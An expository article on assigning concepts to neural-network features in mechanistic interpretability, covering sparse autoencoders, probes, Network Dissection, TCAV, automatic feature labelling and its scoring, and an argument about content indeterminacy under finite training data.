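# Assigning concepts to the learned features of neural networks when training data are finite

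## What a feature is and what it means to assign it a concept

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to explain how a trained neural network behaves by examining its internal parts. They often find a part that becomes active on certain inputs and name it after what those inputs have in common, as with "curve detectors", "dog snout" neurons and "refusal" directions. Researchers look at only a finite number of inputs, but "dog snout" is true or false of every possible image, and many other names would have fit the images they looked at. Interpretability and the philosophy of mind share the questions of whether anything makes one of those names the right one and how a researcher could find out.

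### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the one before. The numbers in these new lists are called activations. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation for a given input is the number at that position.

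*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires for only one concept, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Some neurons in vision models come close to this, but many do not, and single-concept neurons seem to be rare in large language models. A neuron that responds strongly to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic.

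Researchers therefore look at directions as well as neurons. If a layer has d neurons, its activations for an input x form a vector h(x) of d numbers. A direction is another vector φ of the same length, and the activation along it is the weighted sum φ₁h₁(x) + … + φ_d h_d(x). A single neuron is the direction in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. In some parts of a network, these single-neuron directions are not special. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could apply a random invertible matrix to word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words) and its inverse to the weights that follow, and the model would compute the same outputs with completely different neurons. In other layers, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the single-neuron directions special, but a meaningful direction still need not line up with one of them.

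One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network encodes more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space of n dimensions can have only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a tiny network that had to compress five artificial input properties, of unequal importance, into two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network used one dimension for each of the two most important and dropped the other three. When each property was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlap between directions causes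 interference, in which activity along one direction produces a weak signal along its neighbours, and any neuron in such a layer will respond to several properties.

It is less certain how far this applies to large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes superposition in these models as a hypothesis. It cites a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

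### Sparse autoencoders and probes

If meaningful directions need not be neurons, someone has to find them. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first and that rewrites those activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns the vector h into a longer list z, usually several times the length of h. Its decoder multiplies z by a matrix D, whose columns are the dictionary directions, to produce a reconstruction of h. Training minimises, on average over a large body of text or images,

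‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. So only a few SAE units are active for any one input, and a researcher can collect and examine the inputs that activate each unit.

No term in this formula refers to concepts. An SAE produces a set of vectors and coefficients, and attaching words to them is a separate task with its own procedures. The dictionary also depends on choices unrelated to the network under study. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an SAE on the same data from a different random starting point, often fewer than half of the units stay the same. A larger dictionary may split one unit that responds to "bank" into a unit for investment banks and another for river banks. Anyone who names an SAE unit is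 therefore naming a product of both the network's training and the SAE's.

A probe works in the opposite order. The researcher starts with a concept, labels inputs as examples or non-examples of it, and trains a small classifier, often a logistic regression, to predict those labels from the network's activations. The weights of a linear probe then give a direction. Success shows only that the information can be read from the activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that if a probe classifies sentiment with 95% accuracy, many other directions might do about as well, and the probe may be relying on something that is merely correlated with sentiment.

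### Vehicle and content

The literature uses the word "feature" inconsistently for the things that these tools find. Joshi and colleagues list four internal objects called features: single neurons, linear directions, the dictionary elements of an SAE, and the nodes of a circuit (a sub-network that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour). *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reserves the word for an SAE unit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025), features are human-interpretable properties that activations encode. Elhage and colleagues also define features in terms of the input. They consider defining a feature as any function of the input, or as a property that humans can understand, and settle loosely on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which they admit is slightly circular.

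From here on, "feature" means an internal unit or direction whose activation varies with the input. Properties of the input itself, such as being red or containing a stop sign, are not features in this sense. This definition is close to the geometric one that Joshi and colleagues adopt, which leaves it to further evidence whether a feature means anything. The survey by Barez and colleagues also requires a feature to belong to a concept, predict its presence and have a causal bearing on it. That may be a sensible standard for a finished result, but it is awkward to start from when asking which concept a feature has, because nothing would count as a feature until that question was answered.

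Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that does the representing, from its content, which is what the state is about. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. This distinction removes most of the confusion about the word "feature". *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher for interpretability researchers, applies it to neural networks and collects passages from well-known papers where the meaning of "feature" shifts from one sense to the other. Researchers studying the vehicle want to know where in a network some information sits, for instance in a single neuron or in a direction across many neurons. Researchers studying the content want to know what the information is, and the essay's example is whether a vision model represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things.

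A feature is a candidate vehicle of representation, and the label a researcher gives it is a claim about its content, or what it represents. A researcher can know every weight of a direction exactly and still be unsure what the direction represents.

### Concepts that agree on the data

Suppose an image classifier is trained on street photographs, and one of its units fires on every training photograph that contains a stop sign and on no others. "Stop sign" is the obvious label, but "red octagon" fits equally well if every stop sign in those photographs is a red octagon and nothing else in them is. So does some pattern of pixels that all the stop-sign photographs happen to share and that no one has named. The unnamed pattern is a serious candidate, since Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, and they say it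 need not have a natural human description.

These three candidates apply to different things outside the photographs. Stop signs in Japan, for example, are red triangles, and a red octagonal table-top is not a stop sign. The pixel pattern might appear in an image that looks like static to a person.

*Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions* (2021) defines a concept's extension as the set of instances to which the concept applies. Different concepts can have the same extension. The standard example, repeated in *Quantification and Aggregation over Concepts of the Ontology* (2022), is "Morning Star" and "Evening Star", which both refer to the planet Venus. *The Arabic Ontology* (2022), which describes a formal dictionary of Arabic word meanings, therefore treats two concepts as the same only if they have the same instances in every possible state of affairs, not just the actual one.

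For a neural network, all possible inputs can take the place of all possible states of affairs. Let X be the set of every input the network could receive. A concept is a way of sorting X into cases and non-cases, so one can write it as the subset of X that contains its cases. Let S be a finite data set drawn from X. Two concepts A and B are coextensive on S when

A ∩ S = B ∩ S

Two concepts are coextensive on S if they apply to exactly the same items in S, even if they differ elsewhere in X. "Stop sign" and "red octagon" are coextensive on the engineers' photographs, but only "stop sign" applies to the triangular stop sign in a photograph of a Tokyo junction. Under this definition, concepts that agree on all of X count as one concept even if they are worded differently, such as "figure with three straight sides" and "figure with three corners".

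A feature's activation is a number rather than a yes or no, so to compare the feature with a concept one has to pick a threshold and treat every input whose activation exceeds it as a case. A label's rivals are the concepts that fit the activations on S as well as it does. If the label matches the feature perfectly on S, its rivals are exactly the concepts coextensive with it on S. Real labels seldom match perfectly. A rival to an imperfect label needs only an equally good overall score, which it can get by making errors on different inputs, so a looser fit allows more rivals.

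### The network's data and the investigator's data

So far S could be any collection of inputs. In practice, a label depends on two such collections. The network learned from the training data, which therefore affect what features it has. The probing data are the inputs used to examine the trained network or to train the interpretability method itself, and they affect what the investigator concludes. The text or images used to fit an SAE are probing data, because they affect the dictionary but not the network.

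Training data can fail to distinguish between two concepts that a feature might represent. Suppose that the only red octagons in the training photographs are stop signs, and that all the stop signs are octagonal. A unit that fires on all red octagons and a unit that fires on stop signs of every shape would then serve the classifier equally well throughout training, so which one the network learns must depend on something besides the photographs. An investigator can still test how the unit in the finished network behaves by showing the network a Japanese stop sign, which is triangular, and a red octagonal table-top, though this doesn't change what the network learned.

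In the reverse case, the training photographs include foreign stop signs and red table-tops, all correctly labelled, and the network learns a unit that tells them apart, but the investigator examines the network only on photographs of American streets. On those photographs, "red octagon" fits the unit's activations as well as "stop sign" does, so the investigator may well pick the wrong concept, even though the training data had ruled it out. Examining the network on better photographs would easily fix this.

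More photographs of the same kind would not help. Joshi and colleagues make this point about a variant of the SAE that learns from pairs of texts that differ in one or more concepts. The method provably recovers whatever varies between the texts, up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the quantities it recovers will not correspond to sentiment or to topic separately. To test whether the two vary independently, we need a case where only one of them changes, whatever the network learned in training.

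### Not knowing the concept, and there being none to know

An investigator may be unable to decide whether a unit represents "stop sign" or "red octagon" for either of two reasons. The unit may have a definite content, but the investigator does not yet have enough evidence to tell which concept it is. Or there may be no fact about the network, its history or its use that makes either concept the unit's content. Philosophers call the second case content indeterminacy.

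Joshi and colleagues illustrate plain ignorance well with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Someone who can only look at them, weigh them and pick them up cannot tell them apart, but a magnet would reveal a difference that was there all along. When several incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence, they advise stating which explanations remain and what further evidence, such as an intervention on the network or a shift in the data, could narrow them down. They add that results of this kind concern what an investigator can recover and leave open what exists.

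Testing can certainly reduce some of the investigator's uncertainty about the stop-sign unit, because the unit has a definite activation for every possible photograph, whether or not anyone ever takes it. It is less clear that a complete list of activations would settle what the unit's concept is. Suppose the unit fires on a red octagonal table-top. This is a mistake if its concept is "stop sign" but not if its concept is "red octagon", and the list of activations is the same in both cases. One could stipulate that the concept is whatever set of inputs makes the unit fire, but then the unit could never be wrong, and it would make no sense to say that it had mistaken a table-top for a stop sign.

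Error is possible only if something besides the activations determines the concept. A theory of content is an account of what does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) asks what makes a representation about cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. For neural networks, it mentions several candidates: the vehicle's relation to inputs from the environment, to the behaviour it leads to, to the training examples, or to other vehicles in the same network. The investigator's question has an answer that probing could find only if one of these relations selects a single concept, and even then the answer may be hard to find.

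A similar doubt applies to the vehicles. Barez and colleagues ask whether SAEs recover the true underlying features, "if such features exist". Williams and colleagues suspect that much of the field assumes there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. They think the splitting of one SAE unit into several looks like a defect only under that assumption, since biologists describe the same organism at the level of organs, cells or molecules without supposing that only one level is real. The instability of SAE dictionaries does not decide the matter, because researchers would see it whether their methods kept missing a true dictionary or no such dictionary existed. Similarly, failing to choose between two concepts on the available data shows only ignorance. To establish that the choice is indeterminate, one needs a separate argument that no further fact of any kind would settle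 it.

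## How interpretability methods choose a concept for a feature

Most methods for naming a feature rest on a comparison. A researcher runs the network on some inputs, records how strongly the feature responds to each one, and looks for the concept whose presence best matches that record. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, put this into one formula that covers neurons, directions, probes and SAE units alike:

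ĉ = argmax_{c ∈ C} sim(f, c; D)

Here f(x) is the feature's activation on an input x, D is the probing data, and C is a list of candidate concepts. The function sim measures how well a concept agrees with the activations on D, and argmax picks the candidate with the highest sim. Yan and colleagues let c(x) take any value between 0 and 1, to allow for uncertainty about whether a concept applies. For a concept that sorts inputs into cases and non-cases, c(x) is always 0 or 1.

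The formula uses only a concept's values on D. If "stop sign" and "red octagon" apply to the same inputs in D, they get the same score under any choice of sim. They tie if both are on the list, but if only one is, it can be chosen without being compared with the other. Methods differ in their choices of C, D and sim, which determine which other concepts a label must outscore.

### Network Dissection

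Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a fixed list of concepts. Their method applies to convolutional networks, which are image models in which each unit produces a map of activations across the picture instead of a single number. For probing data they built Broden, a collection of images merged from five existing data sets. Most of the images have annotations for every pixel, and these cover 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. The procedure for a single unit has five steps:

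1. Run every image through the network and collect the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold T that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole data set.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the region M where the activation is above T.
4. Compare M with the region L that the annotations assign to a concept, using intersection over union (IoU).
5. Repeat this for every concept, and keep the one with the highest IoU if it is above 0.04.

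The score adds up areas over all the images:

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

It is 1 if the two regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If M and L have the same total area, an overlap of about 8% of that area is enough. Bau and colleagues report that a different cut-off changes how many units count as detectors but not how networks compare with one another.

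Bau and colleagues tested whether any direction would match some concept on a list this long. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them and loses no information. The number of distinct concepts that the method found fell by 80%. So the matches depend on the particular units that the network learned, though the test doesn't show that each unit got the right name.

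The method can miss the right name in several ways. Bau and colleagues warn that a unit will score badly if the concept it matches is missing from Broden, even if people would find that concept natural. The threshold also discards the weakest 99.5% of activations. A unit that responds strongly to stop signs and weakly to anything red will get the same label as one that responds only to stop signs if the weak responses fall below T. Finally, a unit can pass the cut-off for several concepts, but only the top one becomes its label.

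Bau and colleagues also asked paid raters to judge the labels. For each unit, the raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of the patches. Among the units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82% of the labels written by people. Bau and colleagues attributed the poor result in the first layer to the small number of colours and textures in Broden. For one unit, the method chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Raters could easily accept both, because they saw only images that activate the unit, and not other images of horizontal lines that might fail to activate it.

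### How a few images can decide a label

IoU also works on whole images. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, write it in terms of counts. If a unit fires on n_f images, a concept applies to n_c images, and n_fc images belong to both groups, then

IoU = n_fc / (n_f + n_c − n_fc)

Suppose a unit fires on 50 images in the probing data. "Stop sign" applies to 48 images, 46 of which are among the 50, so it scores 46/(50 + 48 − 46) = 46/52 = 0.885. "Red octagon" applies to 49 images, 47 of which are among the 50, so it scores 47/(50 + 49 − 47) = 47/52 = 0.904. The unit gets the label "red octagon" because that concept applies to one more of the 50 images than "stop sign" does.

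Adding two photographs of triangular Japanese stop signs to the probing data can change the label. If the unit fires on both, "stop sign" rises to 48/54 = 0.889 and "red octagon" falls to 47/54 = 0.870, so the label becomes "stop sign". If the unit fires on neither, "stop sign" falls to 46/54 = 0.852 and "red octagon" stays at 0.904. By contrast, adding 1,000 ordinary American stop signs on which the unit fires would leave "red octagon" ahead, by 0.995 to 0.994. Despite these high scores, the choice between the two concepts would still depend on the same few images.

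Neither concept fits the unit perfectly. A concept that applied to exactly the 50 images would score 1, but the method can choose it only if someone has put it on the list.

Yan and colleagues propose measuring how much a label depends on particular images by running the labelling method on many resampled data sets. They draw each set from the probing data with replacement, so some images appear several times and others not at all. They list the labels from most to least frequent, stopping when the list accounts for a chosen share of the runs. They tried this on ResNet-50, an image classifier, with 100 resampled data sets and a share of 95%. Network Dissection gave more stable labels than CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained to match images to text instead of human annotations. CLIP-Dissect also tended to choose more abstract labels, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

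In the stop-sign example, the winning concept may well change from one resampled data set to the next, and the investigator would then know that the choice is fragile. But resampling reuses the images in D. If D contains no triangular stop signs, none of the resampled data sets will either, so a label can be stable because D lacks the images needed to test it. Yan and colleagues also prove how the accuracy of the scores depends on the size of D, but those guarantees assume that the images come from the distribution of interest.

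### Probes and concept activation vectors

Unlike Network Dissection, a probe starts from a chosen concept. If the probe is a logistic regression, it uses a layer's activations h(x) to estimate the probability that the concept applies to x:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h(x) + b)))

The researcher trains the probe by choosing the weights w and the constant b that bring p(x) as close as possible to the annotations c(x), then measures how well it predicts the annotations of held-out inputs. In terms of the general formula, this method fixes the concept and searches over directions w, so it doesn't compare different concepts as names for a direction.

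If the researcher had annotated the same photographs for "red octagon" instead of "stop sign", and both concepts applied to exactly the same photographs in the set, the annotations would have been identical. The same training procedure would then have produced the same probe, so the name of the direction depends only on which concept the researcher had in mind.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, built on this procedure to test whether a concept matters to a network's decisions. To study stripes, for example, they trained a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on pictures of striped things from its activations on random pictures. As few as 30 pictures from a search engine can be enough. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector v that is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped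 examples.

The next step is called Testing with CAVs, or TCAV. Let g_k be the network's score for a class k, such as "zebra", as a function of the layer's activations. The sensitivity of that score to the concept on an image x is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇g_k(h(x)) · v

If S(x) is positive, a small step along v would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. This score depends on how the output responds to v, whereas a probe can be accurate even if its direction has no effect on the output. However, the TCAV score covers only very small changes in activation, while steering can test larger ones.

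Even a random set of pictures yields a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier many times (typically 500), each time with a different batch of random pictures, and keep a result only if the TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test screens out meaningless directions, but it doesn't compare "stop sign" with "red octagon". Random pictures seldom include a red octagon that isn't a stop sign, so a direction for either concept would separate the examples from the random pictures equally well.

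A concept activation vector (CAV) can pick up something other than the concept it is named after. Kim and colleagues trained a CAV on pictures of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The three highest-ranked pictures showed pinstripes, which Kim and colleagues connect with the suits and ties that executives wear. They suggest using such rankings to find biases in the example pictures.

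They also describe a relative CAV, which comes from a classifier trained to distinguish two concepts, such as brown hair and black hair. This is closer to what one would need for the stop-sign unit, but a researcher would first have to find pictures to which only one of "stop sign" and "red octagon" applies.

### Labels written by language models

According to *DECODE* (2026), an SAE typically has 16,384 to 262,144 features, too many to inspect manually. Researchers usually have a language model label the features instead, following a method that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the older GPT-2 XL.

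The researcher runs a large body of text through the network and the SAE, and collects passages that activate the feature, often the ones that activate it most. A language model, the explainer, reads these passages and writes a short description. A second model, the judge, then uses the description to predict the feature's activations on passages that the explainer has not seen. *C2R* (2026), a recent example, sampled 128 features for each SAE, using their activations on 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The explainer read 15 passages for each feature, and the judge, GPT-5-mini, made predictions for 15 others. Its judgements matched those of human annotators 97.3% of the time.

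In this method, the list C contains every phrase the explainer could write, but the method never enumerates them. The judge usually receives only one phrase, so the similarity score mainly checks a label the explainer has already chosen. If "stop sign" and "red octagon" both fit the passages, the explainer will write whichever phrase it is more likely to produce, and the activations do not affect which one it chooses.

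Researchers use several scores for the check:

- In simulation, the judge reads the description and predicts the activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.
- In detection, the judge reads whole passages and says which ones should activate the feature. Researchers usually mix activating passages with random ones.
- In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage carry marks, and the judge says whether the marked tokens fit the description.

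Paulo and colleagues introduced detection and fuzzing in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). Their fuzzing prompt gives the judge five passages at a time, with instructions to accept a passage only if every marked token fits the description. For the description "the tight end position in American football", for example, a mark on "tight end" is correct and a mark on "about" is not.

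If the explainer reads only the passages that activate a feature most strongly, its label may not fit the weaker activations. Some researchers correct for this when they score the label. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses 50 activating passages of 32 tokens, drawn from ten levels of activation, and 50 random passages. Random passages can show that a label is far too broad, but they are less useful for choosing between similar labels such as "stop sign" and "red octagon", since few of them will mention a red octagon that isn't a stop sign.

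Other inputs may be missing from the text altogether. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) sampled SAE features from the small language model Pythia-160M and looked for passages that activated them. They found at least one for 258 features in the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, but for only 215 in Wikipedia. A researcher who used only Wikipedia would have had no basis for labelling the rest.

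Scoring features one by one can also hide a problem with the dictionary. *DECODE* describes pairs of SAE features that each respond to part of one group, such as mathematical terms, with no discernible difference between the parts. Each feature looks coherent by itself, so its score doesn't show that the division between them is arbitrary.

### Testing several hypotheses for one feature

Newer methods let the labelling system choose its own inputs. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of language-model agents that starts with the ten passages that most activate a feature and proposes several explanations of the feature. The instructions require at least one explanation of what should not activate it. The system then writes a short text to test each explanation, runs the text through the network, and measures the feature's activation.

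If the text activates the feature as predicted, the system accepts the explanation. If the prediction is partly right, the system revises the explanation and writes a new test. If the result contradicts the prediction outright, the system keeps the explanation for the moment and tries a different text, but it rejects the explanation if repeated tests fail. At the end, it reviews the evidence, runs more tests if there are gaps, and combines the accepted explanations into a final description. This description can therefore include several explanations for a feature that responds to unrelated things.

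Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features and automatic labels for them, described one feature in the language model Qwen3-4B as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". The feature did not activate when SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", and SAGE's final label mentions only "can't". In Gemma-2-2B, Neuronpedia linked a feature to locks and other tools for coordinating parallel computer programs. SAGE confirmed this on code in several programming languages and found that a sentence about someone turning the lock on a door did not activate the feature. The passages that most strongly activated these features fit both the broader and narrower concepts, and SAGE's new texts distinguished between them. A text about a red octagonal table-top would be a similar test for the stop-sign unit.

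Han and colleagues compared SAGE's labels with Neuronpedia-style labels on 120 features from three language models, using GPT-5 and the same starting passages for both. To measure generative accuracy, a language model writes sentences from the label alone, and the score is the share that activate the feature to at least half of the highest activation in the original ten passages. SAGE scored higher on this measure in all twelve layers they tested. In layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, it scored 0.67 against 0.12 for Neuronpedia, and in layer 11 of Qwen3-4B, 0.23 against 0.12. The difference in predictive accuracy, a form of simulation score, was much smaller. Scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.70 for Neuronpedia and from 0.65 to 0.83 for SAGE, and in one layer the two were equal.

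The difference between the two measures matters because generative accuracy favours narrow labels. If the Qwen feature had responded to every negative contraction, the label "can't" would still have scored perfectly, since every sentence containing "can't" would have activated the feature. Oikarinen and colleagues find the same bias in other evaluations that generate new inputs from the label. The failed tests on "won't" and "don't" rule out this broader response for the Qwen feature, but the large gains in generative accuracy do not show that SAGE's labels are generally the right width. The figures for individual layers are also rough, since each covers only ten features.

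SAGE can test only the explanations that its language models generate. An explanation they don't generate, such as an unnamed pattern of tokens, may also fit all of the test sentences. An explanation can also pass for the wrong reason if the sentence written to test it contains something else that activates the feature. For example, if a test sentence describes a stop sign as red and octagonal, a strong activation supports both "red" and "octagonal" as labels.

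### Tests of the scores

These methods choose or check labels by their scores, so it matters whether a better label gets a higher score. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that fires on pets and is shown six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit fires on the dogs and the cat. Recall, the share of activating pictures to which the label applies, is 1 for both "pet" and "animal". Precision, the share of pictures covered by the label that activate the unit, is 1 for "pet", "dog" and "cat". IoU is 1 only for "pet", and is 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

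Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests for 18 scoring metrics. The Missing Labels Test removes a random half of the cases from the correct concept, which makes it too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds random cases until the concept applies to twice as many inputs, which makes it too broad. A good metric should give the altered concept a lower score in both tests. They ran the tests on units from vision and language models, and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. To pass, a metric had to show a noticeable drop in score more than 90% of the time in every version. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the closely related F1-score, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

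The table gives their results for seven of the metrics on real units. The last column comes from a separate experiment on units whose correct concept is known, such as those in a classifier's final layer. It measures how reliably each metric ranks correct labels above incorrect ones. A perfect metric scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.

| Metric | Score drops when cases are missing | Score drops when cases are added | Ranking of known concepts |
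|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.877 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.804 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.765 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.722 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.672 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.661 |

AUC measures how well a score separates activating inputs from the rest. Most of the failures involve rare concepts. If a concept applies to one input in 10,000, doubling the number of inputs it applies to changes the accuracy by only 0.0001. Recall instead fails because it ignores every input on which the unit doesn't fire. The raters who checked Network Dissection's labels were in effect measuring recall, so they couldn't detect labels that were too broad.

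Correlation penalizes overly broad labels on an ordinary sample, but not on one that is half top-activating inputs and half random ones. The mixed sample contains too few of the ordinary inputs to which a broad label wrongly applies. Bills and colleagues chose their simulation passages this way, and many detection tests use a similar mixture, so their scores for broad labels are probably too high as well.

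Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing these tests is a minimum requirement. The tests add and remove cases at random, though the researchers got nearly identical results when they broadened concepts in a meaningful way, such as from a category to its parent category. A rival concept that covers the same inputs as the label is neither too broad nor too narrow on the probing data, so even the best metric cannot distinguish the two.

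A high score may also reflect how researchers built the test. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 SAE features of GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia cuts its activating passages around the strongest activation, which falls on the middle token 91.3% of the time. The middle token is therefore nearly always marked in activating passages, but it is almost never marked in non-activating ones. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without reading the label, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating passages) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges.

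Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. If the marks in non-activating passages are placed at random, the rule's score falls to 0.880. Another rule only counts the marks, so their positions don't affect its score of 0.969. These results don't show that the judges used such shortcuts, and in the few cases where the mark's position pointed to the wrong answer, the judges seldom followed it. But a score of 0.838 is weak evidence for a label when rules that ignore the label score higher.

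Chen suggests comparing each score with the best score such a rule can achieve and with the score for a label from another feature. On passages cut at random positions, a commercial model called Jev had a simulation score of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. So automatic labels can contain real information about a feature, even if the usual scores are too high.

van der Ben and colleagues asked whether a feature would get a similar score if a researcher repeated the evaluation with different choices. They measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

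ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

They treat ICC values below 0.5 as poor. When they drew a new sample of activating passages from the same text, the ICC for simulation was about zero in both Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, while the ICC for detection was 0.18 and 0.07. Changing the explainer affected detection less, with values of 0.75 and 0.85. Rewording the label left simulation scores fairly stable, at 0.86 and 0.93, but the values for fuzzing were 0.24 and 0.27. This is a problem for fuzzing because a paraphrase should express the same concept.

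Average scores hide much of the variation in individual features' scores. Across four bodies of text, the mean detection score for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, while the scores of individual features rose and fell. Some of that movement may be legitimate, since a feature that responds to computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. But when two samples were drawn from the same body of text, the ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores in each sample overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Choosing the best-labelled features from a single run may therefore be largely random.

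The same noise affects the choice between two labels for one feature. Chen used Jev to score all 105 labels that Neuronpedia offered for 49 features, once on Neuronpedia's own passages and once on passages cut at random positions. The same label ranked first on both sets for 36 of the 49 features, compared with about 24 expected by chance. But when Chen split each set in half, the top label differed between the halves for 25% of features in one set and 31% in the other, about as often as it differed between the two full sets. Chen concludes that around ten passages per feature are too few for the judge to identify the best available label.

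## The argument that training data leave the concept open

With enough passages and a reliable judge, a researcher could find out which of two labels fits a feature better. If both fit equally well, the researcher might look to the network's training for a reason to choose one. According to the following argument, training cannot supply that reason:

1. Training shapes a feature using a finite number of inputs.
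2. If one concept fits the feature on those inputs, many other concepts are coextensive with it on them.
3. Training responds only to those inputs.
4. Therefore, training alone does not favour any one of these concepts over the others.

If we also assume that nothing apart from training could give the feature a content, then no fact determines which of the concepts it represents, and its content is indeterminate.

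### The premises

Premise 1 is true of every trained network, but the range of the inputs matters more than their number. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, points out that even the best possible predictor has definite outputs only for inputs that can occur. For any other input, one output is as good as another. So if engineers photograph only streets without triangular stop signs, even an unlimited number of photographs would leave open how the network should classify a triangular stop sign.

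Premise 2 follows from the definition of a concept as a set of possible inputs. Adding one photograph of something else, which nobody has taken yet, to the set of all photographs of stop signs produces a different concept that agrees with "stop sign" on all the training data. At least one rival to "stop sign" remains even if arbitrary sets of photographs don't count as concepts. Freiesleben, for example, counts something as a human concept only if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. This rule excludes nearly all of the rivals but allows "red octagon", which is enough to leave the choice open.

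Premise 3 is false as stated. A network often has more adjustable weights than training examples, in which case infinitely many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, reaches one of these settings by small steps from a random starting point. Which one it reaches depends on the starting point and the network's architecture as well as on the data. In a convolutional network, for instance, each neuron takes its input only from neighbouring positions, so patterns within a small patch are easier to learn than patterns spread across the whole picture. Researchers call such influences inductive biases and have measured some of them.

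Including these biases in premise 3 weakens the conclusion. The data do not favour "stop sign" over "red octagon", but the whole training process may well make one kind of unit more likely than the other. The finished unit also has a definite response to a red octagonal table-top, so the argument does not show that its behaviour on new inputs is open.

The argument is stronger as an argument about content. Suppose the network's biases favour colour and simple shapes, and the unit therefore fires on the table-top. The biases explain the response, but we can't tell from them whether it is a mistake.

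The argument is also stronger for internal features than for a network's final output. Training compares the output with the correct answer, but it has no correct answer for a hidden unit, which it changes only in ways that should improve the output. Even if engineers chose their photographs so carefully that only "stop sign" fitted the correct answers, a hidden unit could still respond to every red octagon, as long as later layers excluded the octagons that weren't stop signs.

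### Kinds of rival

Rival concepts differ in how easily a researcher could think of them and test them. The table gives an example of each kind of rival for a unit labelled "stop sign". In every case, the training photographs happen to contain nothing that would distinguish the rival from "stop sign".

| Kind of rival | Example | Input that would separate it from "stop sign" |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Red octagon | A red octagonal table-top |
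| Disjunction | Stop sign or a certain film poster | The poster |
| Narrower concept | Octagonal stop sign | A triangular Japanese stop sign |
| Wider concept | Stop sign or give-way sign | A give-way sign |
| Goodman-style concept | Stop sign in images up to a certain brightness, speed-limit sign in brighter ones | A stop sign in a very bright image |
| Property without a name | Some complicated pattern of pixels | Unknown until someone finds one |

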